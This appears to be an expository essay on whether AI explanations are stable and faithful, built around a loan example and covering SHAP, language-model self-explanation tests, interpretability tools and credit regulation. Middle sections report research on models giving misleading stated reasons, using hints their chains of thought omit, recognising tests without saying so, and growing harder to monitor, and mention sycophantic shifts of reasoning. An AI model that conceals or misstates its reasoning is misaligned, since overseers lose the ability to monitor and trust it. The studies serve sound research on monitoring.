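Suppose a lender's model gets 20 of every 100 decisions wrong, and the loan officer sees two sets of reasons for each decision. If the two sets conflict in half of the wrong decisions and a tenth of the right ones, then 10 wrong and 8 right decisions have conflicting reasons, and 10 wrong and 72 right decisions have consistent ones. The chance that a decision is wrong is 56% when its reasons conflict and 12% when they are consistent. The officer therefore has good grounds to trust the consistent cases more.

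The lender then fixes the random seed, so the two sets always agree. The model still gets 20 decisions wrong, but now all 100 come with consistent reasons. An officer who has learned that consistent reasons mean a 12% risk of error will underestimate the real risk of 20%. The officer also can no longer use consistency to choose which decisions to check, because, like the polished interface, it is the same whether the model is right or wrong.

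The conclusion changes if the conflicts come only from sampling error. Suppose they affect 30% of right decisions and 30% of wrong ones. Then 20% of decisions are wrong whether or not the reasons conflict, so a conflict doesn't make an error more likely. An officer who reviewed the conflicting cases would waste time and might overturn good decisions. Removing the conflicts would do no harm, as long as the officer did not take the new consistency as a sign of accuracy.

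Real explanations probably lie between these extremes. Hwang and colleagues found that stable SHAP explanations were linked to confident predictions, which suggests that instability carries some information, but a confident prediction can still be wrong. A lender would need to check past loans with known outcomes to see whether unstable explanations accompany more mistakes.

In the setting Kim and colleagues studied, people accepted about 80% of the wrong answers that came with an explanation, including those whose explanation contained a contradiction. Removing the contradictions but leaving the answers wrong would have raised acceptance to about 83%, if people had then treated every explanation like the consistent ones. By this rough estimate, the harm is about three more errors accepted per 100 wrong answers. The increase is small because only a quarter of the explanations contained a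 contradiction, and most people accepted those answers anyway. Nobody has tested the edited explanations, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

A warning may also lower trust without changing what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in a language model's answers about research papers to supporting evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the model when they used the interface ($p = 0.015$), but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change in reliance.

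## What does consistency show when a language model explains itself?

When a loan officer asks a language model to assess Alice's application and explain its answer, the model might recommend refusal and say that the loan is too large for her income. This is a self-explanation, because the model that produced the answer also writes the reason. SHAP, by contrast, is a separate program. Its figures can mislead, but they depend on how the model responds to altered applications, whereas a self-explanation may not. Language models learn from human writing that includes many sensible reasons for refusing loans, so a model could write a reason that fits its answer even if something else in the application produced that answer.

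A language model can explain itself after it answers, or beforehand by writing out steps in a chain of thought. A chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model takes its own text as input when it continues, but the answer may not depend on the written steps. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that either kind of explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model decided.

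### What the tests compare

Researchers have devised many tests of whether self-explanations are faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure only whether a model's outputs agree with one another. In one of their examples, a simplified version of a test by Atanasova and colleagues (2023), the model reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second.

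1. The first statement is "3! = 1×2×3" and the second is "3! = 2×3". The model answers that the first implies the second, because 1×2×3 means 2×3.
2. The tester inserts two words into the second statement, which becomes "3! = one times 2×3".
3. The model now answers "neutral", meaning that the first statement neither implies nor contradicts the second. Its reason is that 2×3 = 3!.
4. The tester looks for the inserted words in the new explanation. They changed the answer but the explanation leaves them out, so the tester judges it unfaithful.

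The tester never examines how the model reached either answer. Suppose a language model's explanations always mention anything unusual in a loan application, whether or not it mattered. If the tester adds to Alice's application that she keeps bees and the answer changes, the explanation will mention the bees and pass the test. If the answer stays the same, the explanation may still give the bees as a reason, but the test doesn't count such cases.

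Failing the test does not prove that an explanation is inaccurate, either. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word can shift the model's focus to another part of the text. An explanation that cites that part might then be accurate even though it omits the inserted word.

Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model might use different parameters to answer and to explain and still produce outputs that agree. They ran several existing tests on 11 open language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows some results for two of the models on a task like the one above. The first test is for explanations written after the answer, and the others are for chains of thought.

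| What the tester does | When the explanation passes | LLaMA 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts words into the question | The answer stays the same, or the explanation mentions the words | 65% | 58% |
| Suggests a wrong answer | The answer stays the same, or the reasoning mentions the suggestion | 1% | 100% |
| Rewords the start of the reasoning | The answer stays the same | 47% | 100% |
| Cuts the reasoning short | The answer changes | 53% | 0% |
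| Adds a mistake to the reasoning | The answer changes | 58% | 0% |

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, hardly responds to such edits, so it gets a perfect score on two tests that reward an unchanged answer and zero on the two that penalise one. None of these scores shows whether its explanations are true. The LLaMA 2 results vary widely, from 1% to 58% on the chain-of-thought tests alone, so a researcher could present the model as almost always unfaithful or as faithful more than half the time, depending on the test.

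Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which needs no edits. It uses SHAP to estimate how much each word of the input contributes to the answer, $c^P$, and to the explanation, $c^E$, and then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c^P_j\, c^E_j}{\lVert c^P \rVert\, \lVert c^E \rVert}.$$

If three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the score is 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46. Identical contributions would score 1. For explanations written after the answer in the task above, LLaMA 2 7B averaged −0.11 and the version trained for conversation averaged 0.13, so neither model used the input in very similar ways when answering and explaining.

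CC-SHAP's results also varied very little across reruns. A language model often words its explanation differently each time, but the input contributions stayed almost the same when the wording changed. The results of the other tests varied considerably with the wording.

Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency, although it comes closer to the model's workings. They think an explanation can be faithful only if the inputs contribute to it much as they contribute to the decision, but this is open to doubt. Suppose a model truthfully writes that Alice's postcode made no difference to its decision. The postcode must contribute to that sentence, since the model could not otherwise mention it, but it contributed nothing to the decision.

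### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the premise that if an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to related questions.

They tested this with 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is likely to leave, and explained its answers. The researchers then paired each question with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two facts, such as the patient's age, which gave 7,000 pairs.

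Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as observers. They saw the original question, the answer and the related question, and predicted how the model would answer the related one, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues calculated what they call normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}},$$

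where Acc is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they close 10 of the 30 points that were missing, and NSG is 33%.

Explanations helped for every model. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The benefit varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for questions about diabetes but 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The stated principle fits the first answer, and only the second answer shows that it did not govern the choice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for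 the same dilemma. Across models, about 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly.

Some of the remaining errors arose because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs is hard to predict. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer could score at most 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B and 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B. The measured scores were about 35% for both, so unstable answers explain only part of the shortfall.

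An explanation might also help an observer just because it contains good general reasoning about heart disease. To check this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The second model had no information about how the first had reached its answer.

| Model family | NSG with self-explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
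|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is reliable but small. Explanations from an unrelated model provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so an outsider could have supplied most of the information that helped the observers.

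An explanation can also help an observer while giving the wrong reason. Lakkaraju and Bastani's rules predicted the bail model's decisions almost perfectly without mentioning race, which the model used. Similarly, a language model might base its decisions on applicants' postcodes but cite their incomes, which tend to vary with postcode. Changing only the income would expose the error. But the related questions come from real records that may differ in two facts, so income and postcode may well change together.

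This is still a test of consistency by Parcalabescu and Frank's standard, because it compares an explanation with the model's other answers. It is more demanding than most, because the explanation has to fit answers the model had not yet given. Mayne and colleagues warn that NSG describes the average case and guarantees nothing about the worst case. They also tested models that had no clear incentive to hide their reasoning.

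### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Other tests check whether a model's explanation leaves out a hint that influenced its answer. The tester adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that the answer is probably A, and checks whether the model switches to A. If it does, the hint very probably influenced the answer, and a complete account of the reasoning should mention it.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied this idea to models that produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and found that they sometimes used a hint without mentioning it. In such cases the written steps may still look entirely consistent. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace the problem to training, which rewards a chain of thought for leading to the right answer but not for accurately describing how the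 model got there.

This finding is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' more positive one. An explanation can omit a hint and still describe how the model treats the other facts in a question, which helps an observer predict its answers when there is no hint. A hint test is better at showing that a particular explanation is incomplete, but it cannot find an influence that the tester has not thought of. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model may be unable to report a hint that it does not recognise as a hint.

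Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because newer models follow misleading hints less often and testers have fewer cases to examine. Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem." They quote Anthropic, which admitted in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether reasoning was faithful.

A tidy chain of thought is weaker evidence of how a model solved a problem if the model could have solved it without writing anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and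 colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Features inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes between reading the input and producing the output. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one usually plays a part in representing many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to untangle them. It turns an activation $h$ into a code in which only a few entries are active, and then rebuilds the activation from that code. In a common version, training minimises

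$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation, $z_i$ is the strength of entry $i$ in the code, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many entries. Each entry stands for a direction among the activations, called a feature. Nothing in the formula requires features to be meaningful, but many turn out to be. A person or another language model names each one afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most.

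Different sets of features can satisfy this formula about equally well. One training run might produce a single feature for cities in Texas, and another might produce separate features for Dallas and Houston. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when only the random seed changes. A position paper from the same year urged researchers to prioritize consistent features across training runs.

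Unlike a lender's retrained credit model, the language model here stays the same and only the tool that explains it changes, so differences between the features cannot reflect a change in the language model. An auditor who monitors a feature linked to deception would reasonably want to know whether it would appear again in another run. But two different sets of features can both be accurate if one is more detailed, such as when one has a single feature for Texas and the other has features for its cities.

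A feature that appears consistently across training runs can still be given the wrong name. Suppose every run produces a feature that is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It might represent Texas or large cities in the southern United States, and finding it again in ten more runs would not show which. Šekrst and Geld note that the usual check on a name has the same weakness. It measures how well the name predicts when the feature will be active, so it can favour a name that describes something merely correlated with what the feature does.

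An experiment can provide better evidence. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that a feature they had labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If the labels had been wrong, the model could easily have given some other answer. The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, but the answer came from the model itself, so the researchers were not just checking one part of their tool against another.

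### Descriptions that survive a round trip

Experiments like this take a lot of work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes activations directly in English. They train two copies of the language model. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. The quality of the result is the fraction of variance explained,

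$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect recovery gives 1. The researchers reached 0.6 to 0.8 with three Claude models. At 0.7, the error is 30% of what it would be for someone who always guessed the average.

Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. The company instead counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. This is another consistency test, since it measures how well two networks agree after training together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable by first training both networks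 on ordinary summaries and then penalising the verbalizer for drifting from that style.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful round trip shows only that a description identifies an activation. In their example, the first part of a description is that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. People would read the second part as the explanation, but the first may be all that the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the second part would not affect the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new wording made the reconstruction less accurate.

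Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support part of this argument. They removed single claims about the input text from descriptions and found that removing true claims damaged the reconstruction most. Removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false ones, a difference that would not be expected if reconstruction tested only truth. The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions.

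The critique weakens the findings Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report less, because they checked them in other ways. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In another case, descriptions suggested that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar edits throughout the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The planned rhyme changed about half the time.

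Such checks are hardest where people most want to use the method. Descriptions sometimes suggest that a model has recognised a test even though the model doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions were less common when they made the test more realistic, as expected if the descriptions were right. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result would be the same if the activation only registered that a prompt looked artificial. They propose testing a sample of claims by altering the activation and watching what the model does. They would also report the error rate for claims that people can check, and treat it as a minimum for claims they cannot. Their conceptual paper shows that the score cannot guarantee that an explanation is correct, but it does not measure how often explanations are wrong.

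*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a verbalizer only rewords the input. Three versions of a model, each trained to conceal a different word, received the same text, and the verbalizer produced a different description for each. The descriptions therefore depend on the model, unlike the saliency maps that still outlined a bird after researchers had randomised the network's weights.

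But an explanation that depends on the model can still contain false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested a published verbalizer by reversing individual claims in its descriptions. It attributes the weakness of the round-trip test to the training objective, regardless of the model or its size. Rewarding the verbalizer for well-supported claims did not help. The score rose because the metric counted different sentences, not because more of the claims had support.

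Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes descriptions of a model's activations more useful for predicting its behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found a roughly constant rate of invented details. Chen's result also affects how to interpret Mayne and colleagues' study, although that study concerns a different kind of explanation. If descriptions can predict behaviour better while containing more false claims, successful prediction cannot show that each stated reason is true. Chen proposes training the verbalizer to distinguish ranges of possible activations instead of recovering a single one. On three families of models, this kept the gain in usefulness while slowing the growth in unsupported details.

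Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitoring its models. Lindsey says his team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that could have an effect within about 18 months, partly because reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

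## What should happen when an explanation changes?

Suppose Alice's first refusal letter gave her income as the main reason and added that £55,000 would have been enough. Six months later she earns £55,000 and reapplies for the same loan. The lender has since retrained its model, and the new model rejects her because she is using 60% of her available credit. She was using 60% the first time too, but the old model gave it little weight. The lender could respond in four ways.

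| Response | What Alice learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old reason | Her income is too low | This is false, and she may spend another six months trying to earn more |
| Show the new reason silently | She is using too much of her available credit | She cannot tell why the earlier advice failed |
| Explain the change | The lender has a new model, which gives more weight to credit use | The lender has to find out why the reason changed |
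| Withhold the explanation | A member of staff will decide her application | The decision takes longer and costs more |

Continuing to show the old reason would score best on any measure of stability under retraining, but it is the only option that misinforms the user. Showing the new reason without announcing the change is at least accurate. It may also damage trust less than researchers often assume, since Wang and Yin found no clear sign that people mind a change of reasons in itself. But their participants knew about the update, and none had spent months acting on the old reasons.

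### Finding out what changed

Before the lender can explain the change, it has to rule out other causes. Alice's application differs from her first, and the explanation software may have drawn an unrepresentative sample. A lender that has kept its old model can run the old and new models on both applications.

| | First application (£50,000) | Second application (£55,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Refused, mainly for income | Approved |
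| New model | Refused, mainly for credit use | Refused, mainly for credit use |

Here the change of model caused the refusal, because the old model would have approved the second application, as promised in the letter. If the old model had refused it too, either the original advice was wrong or something else in Alice's application had got worse. The lender should also rerun the explanation with several random seeds. If credit use comes first in some runs and loan length in others, the lender has no good basis for telling Alice that the model now gives more weight to credit use.

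### Keeping explanations coherent

Dix, Turchi and colleagues, in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* (2025), start from the expectations that explanations create between people. If a man says he chose a meal because he prefers sausages to poultry, his friends expect him to choose sausages the next time he has the option. An explanation of an AI decision creates similar expectations about later decisions.

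Here $e_X$ is the explanation of an earlier case $X$, and $e_X[Y]$ is what that explanation implies about a new case $Y$. A later decision may contradict $e_X[Y]$, or agree with it but come with different reasoning. Alice's first letter implied that an income of £55,000 would be enough, so her second refusal contradicts it. If the letter had only listed income as the largest factor, the second refusal would not have contradicted it. A lender could therefore avoid contradicting itself by writing vaguer letters, but these would be less useful to applicants.

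Dix and colleagues propose four strategies:

- Highlight the inconsistency. The system stores its earlier decisions and explanations, checks each new decision against them, and tells the user when they do not match.
- Explain the inconsistency. The system looks for training examples that justify it. In Alice's case, these might be recent borrowers who earned about £55,000, used most of their credit and defaulted.
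- Constrain the model. The developer invents training examples close to the earlier case, labels them to fit the old explanation and includes them in training.
- Ensure consistency. The system turns each explanation into a rule, which replaces the model for similar cases.

Constraining the model is a more targeted version of training methods such as weight decay, which limit how much explanations change in general. But the invented examples may be false. If people who use most of their credit do default more often, examples labelled to fit Alice's old letter would train the model to predict the opposite.

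To ensure consistency, the system first checks whether a new application falls inside a "patch", the neighbourhood of a case it has already explained. If so, it applies the stored rule. Otherwise it uses the model, explains the decision and stores that explanation as a new patch. Inside a patch, the explanation is necessarily faithful because the rule now makes the decision.

Dix and colleagues warn that keeping old patches after the model changes can increase instability at their boundaries. Suppose Alice's patch covers applications like hers with incomes from £45,000 to £60,000, and its rule approves anyone who earns at least £55,000, so she gets her loan. Someone who earns £61,000 and also uses 60% of their credit falls outside the patch, so the new model refuses them, and earning more has left them worse off.

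They also suggest measuring closeness by

$$d(X,Y) = \sum_f w_f\,(X_f - Y_f)^2,$$

where $w_f$ is the importance of feature $f$ in the explanation. This could work against Alice. Suppose income has a weight of 0.8 and loan length 0.1, and the patch extends to a distance of 0.5. Changing the loan length by one unit (after rescaling) moves her 0.1, but raising her income by one unit moves her 0.8 and takes her out of the patch. The patch would be narrowest for the feature that she was advised to change. Dix and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to make the patch reach both sides of any threshold in the explanation. Alice's patch would then have to include some incomes above £55,000.

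The proposal would keep a patch after retraining only if no new training examples lie close to it. Alice's rule would lapse if the lender had learned something new about borrowers like her. This protects the lender, but Alice may need the rule in exactly that situation.

Dix and colleagues present these strategies as a partial roadmap and do not test them. A lender that wants to keep its word could more simply promise to honour the advice in each refusal letter for, say, a year. It would bear the cost only for applicants who had received that advice. The lender could then truthfully tell Alice in her approval letter that it had applied its earlier terms.

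Some changes of explanation should be resisted. Dix and colleagues point to research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user even when this means abandoning correct reasoning. If Alice told a chatbot that credit use could not be the problem, it might give her another reason, even though neither the credit model nor her application had changed. Checking the chatbot's answer against the stored explanation would reveal the discrepancy.

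### Giving a range instead of a single figure

The lender could also have written a better first letter. If £55,000 was only just enough, a small update to the model might make it too little. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as £57,000 to £62,000, in which the model would approve the loan. This should make the advice less likely to fail after an update, though no range would help Alice if the updated model refused her for another reason.

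Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether ranges help people work with a model. They asked 236 people to estimate the prices of Dutch houses and randomly assigned each person to see no explanation, SHAP values, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it €50,000 lower.

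For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction before estimating the true price. Those shown interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than those shown no explanation, by 0.164 on a standardised scale. The improvements with single-point counterfactuals (0.123) and SHAP values (0.097) were not significant. But the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that intervals are better than single points.

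Röber and colleagues interpret the smaller errors as better understanding of the model. A simpler possibility is that people given interval counterfactuals moved their estimates closer to a fairly good prediction. In a more direct test of understanding, participants guessed what the model would predict for the next 20 houses, and none of the explanations made a significant difference.

Finally, for each of 30 more houses, participants chose whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the AI. Better estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. When participants could see all ten features of a house, the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. When Röber and colleagues hid three of the features, this difference disappeared, and every group chose the AI more than half the time. People who lack information already have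 a good reason to defer to the AI, so an explanation may add little.

The extra reliance on the AI probably improved the participants' scores, since its estimates tended to be closer to the true price than their own. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose which houses to estimate themselves, and those houses may have been harder or easier to price than the rest.

Röber and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not vary the model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether participants' trust was warranted. The model also never changed, so the results cannot show how people would react if an update moved the range.

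### Withholding a poor explanation

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose a filter for explanations that are too poor to show. Their method, REX, withholds the prediction along with the explanation and leaves the decision to a person. If $f$ is the model, $e$ the explanation method and $x$ the case, the system's output is

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \text{no answer} & \text{if } \phi(x,f,e) < \tau, \\ \bigl(f(x),\, e(f,x)\bigr) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

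where $\phi$ scores the quality of the explanation and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable score. A lender with enough staff to review a tenth of its applications could set $\tau$ so that REX rejects about that many.

REX learns $\phi$ from examples, each containing feature attributions, measurements of their faithfulness and stability, and a label that marks the explanation as good or bad. Here stability means how much explanations of the same prediction can vary. People help label the examples because no measurement can determine whether they will find an explanation satisfactory. They can also flag individual features whose attributions look wrong, and REX uses these flags to generate extra training examples.

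Stradiotti and colleagues first tested REX on five datasets with simulated human judgements. An explanation counted as good only if it was outside both the least faithful 10% and the least stable 10%, and gave sensible weights to features the researchers had marked as relevant or irrelevant. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5, and REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99.

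The model's confidence was a poor guide to the quality of its explanations. On sleep data, ranking explanations by confidence gave an AUROC of 0.24, which means that bad explanations tended to accompany the more confident predictions. Stability alone was also a weak guide, with an AUROC of 0.57 on the same data, compared with 0.67 for faithfulness, 0.76 for a version trained only on plausibility, and 0.77 for the full method.

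These tests favour REX, because its inputs included the measurements that helped define a good explanation. In a harder test, a model estimated the chance that each of 1,050 football shots would lead to a goal, and five people rated the SHAP explanation of each estimate. REX scored 0.64 and the best alternative 0.53. Even this result may be optimistic, since Stradiotti and colleagues removed explanations that the raters disagreed on.

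The raters could judge plausibility but not faithfulness, so training a filter on their ratings risks rejecting explanations that are true but unwelcome. In three of the simulated datasets, the researchers chose the "irrelevant" features because of concerns about fairness or spurious correlation. A faithful explanation showing that a model relied on such a feature could therefore count as bad. Passing the case to a person would protect that applicant, but the lender should also study the rejected explanations, because they may reveal a fault in the model.

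REX would not necessarily flag the change in Alice's letters. The new reason may be faithful, plausible and the same on every rerun, in which case the filter should accept it. The filter is more useful when the reason changed because of sampling error. Stradiotti and colleagues did not test whether people who use the filter make better decisions or trust the system more appropriately.

### What the authorities require

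In the United States, a lender that refuses Alice credit cannot withhold its reasons. It could use a filter like REX before deciding, but if a staff member then refused her, she would still be entitled to reasons. Those reasons must be accurate under the official interpretation of Regulation B in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014). According to the supplement, a lender that follows the interpretation in good faith is protected from civil liability.

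This requires accuracy, not stability. If Alice's income played no part in the second refusal, the lender would break the rule by repeating the old reason and comply by sending the new one, whatever the first letter contained. The requirement also gives lenders no incentive to mention that their model has changed.

Section 615(b) of the US Fair Credit Reporting Act separately covers refusals based on information from third parties other than credit reference agencies. According to the text reproduced on regalert.today, the lender must tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask in writing for the reasons.

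In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses.

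Article 86 mentions neither accuracy nor stability. It arguably implies that explanations must be accurate, because a false reason does not explain the main elements of "the decision taken". The same phrase is evidence against an implied duty of stability, since it refers to one decision rather than a series.

The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records, and Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. But the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 has no practical effect. The Commission explained this while the law was still a proposal, in slides that the Council of the European Union circulated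 as *Omnibus VII* (2025).

Alice might have to wait even after that date, because the amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender might argue that routine retraining is not such a change. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

Bank supervisors want explanations for a different reason, which is to help banks understand and control their models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, reviews supervisors' guidance. Few national authorities have specific rules on managing model risk, and many of those rules do not mention explainability. One standard, from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, comes close to the subject of stable explanations.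 It expects banks to monitor whether changing conditions have affected a model's stability, but this refers to the model's behaviour, not its explanations.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy and instability among the limitations of current explanation methods. They treat both as risks for banks to manage and do not set a standard for either. The paper is not binding, and its views are the authors' own.

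Its main suggestion is that supervisors may have to allow complex models that perform better but are harder to explain, if banks add adequate safeguards. The paper also describes guidance for insurers. For example, an insurer could use Shapley values or LIME while recognising their limits, choose a simpler model where the risks are high, or add human oversight where it cannot explain a complex model well enough.
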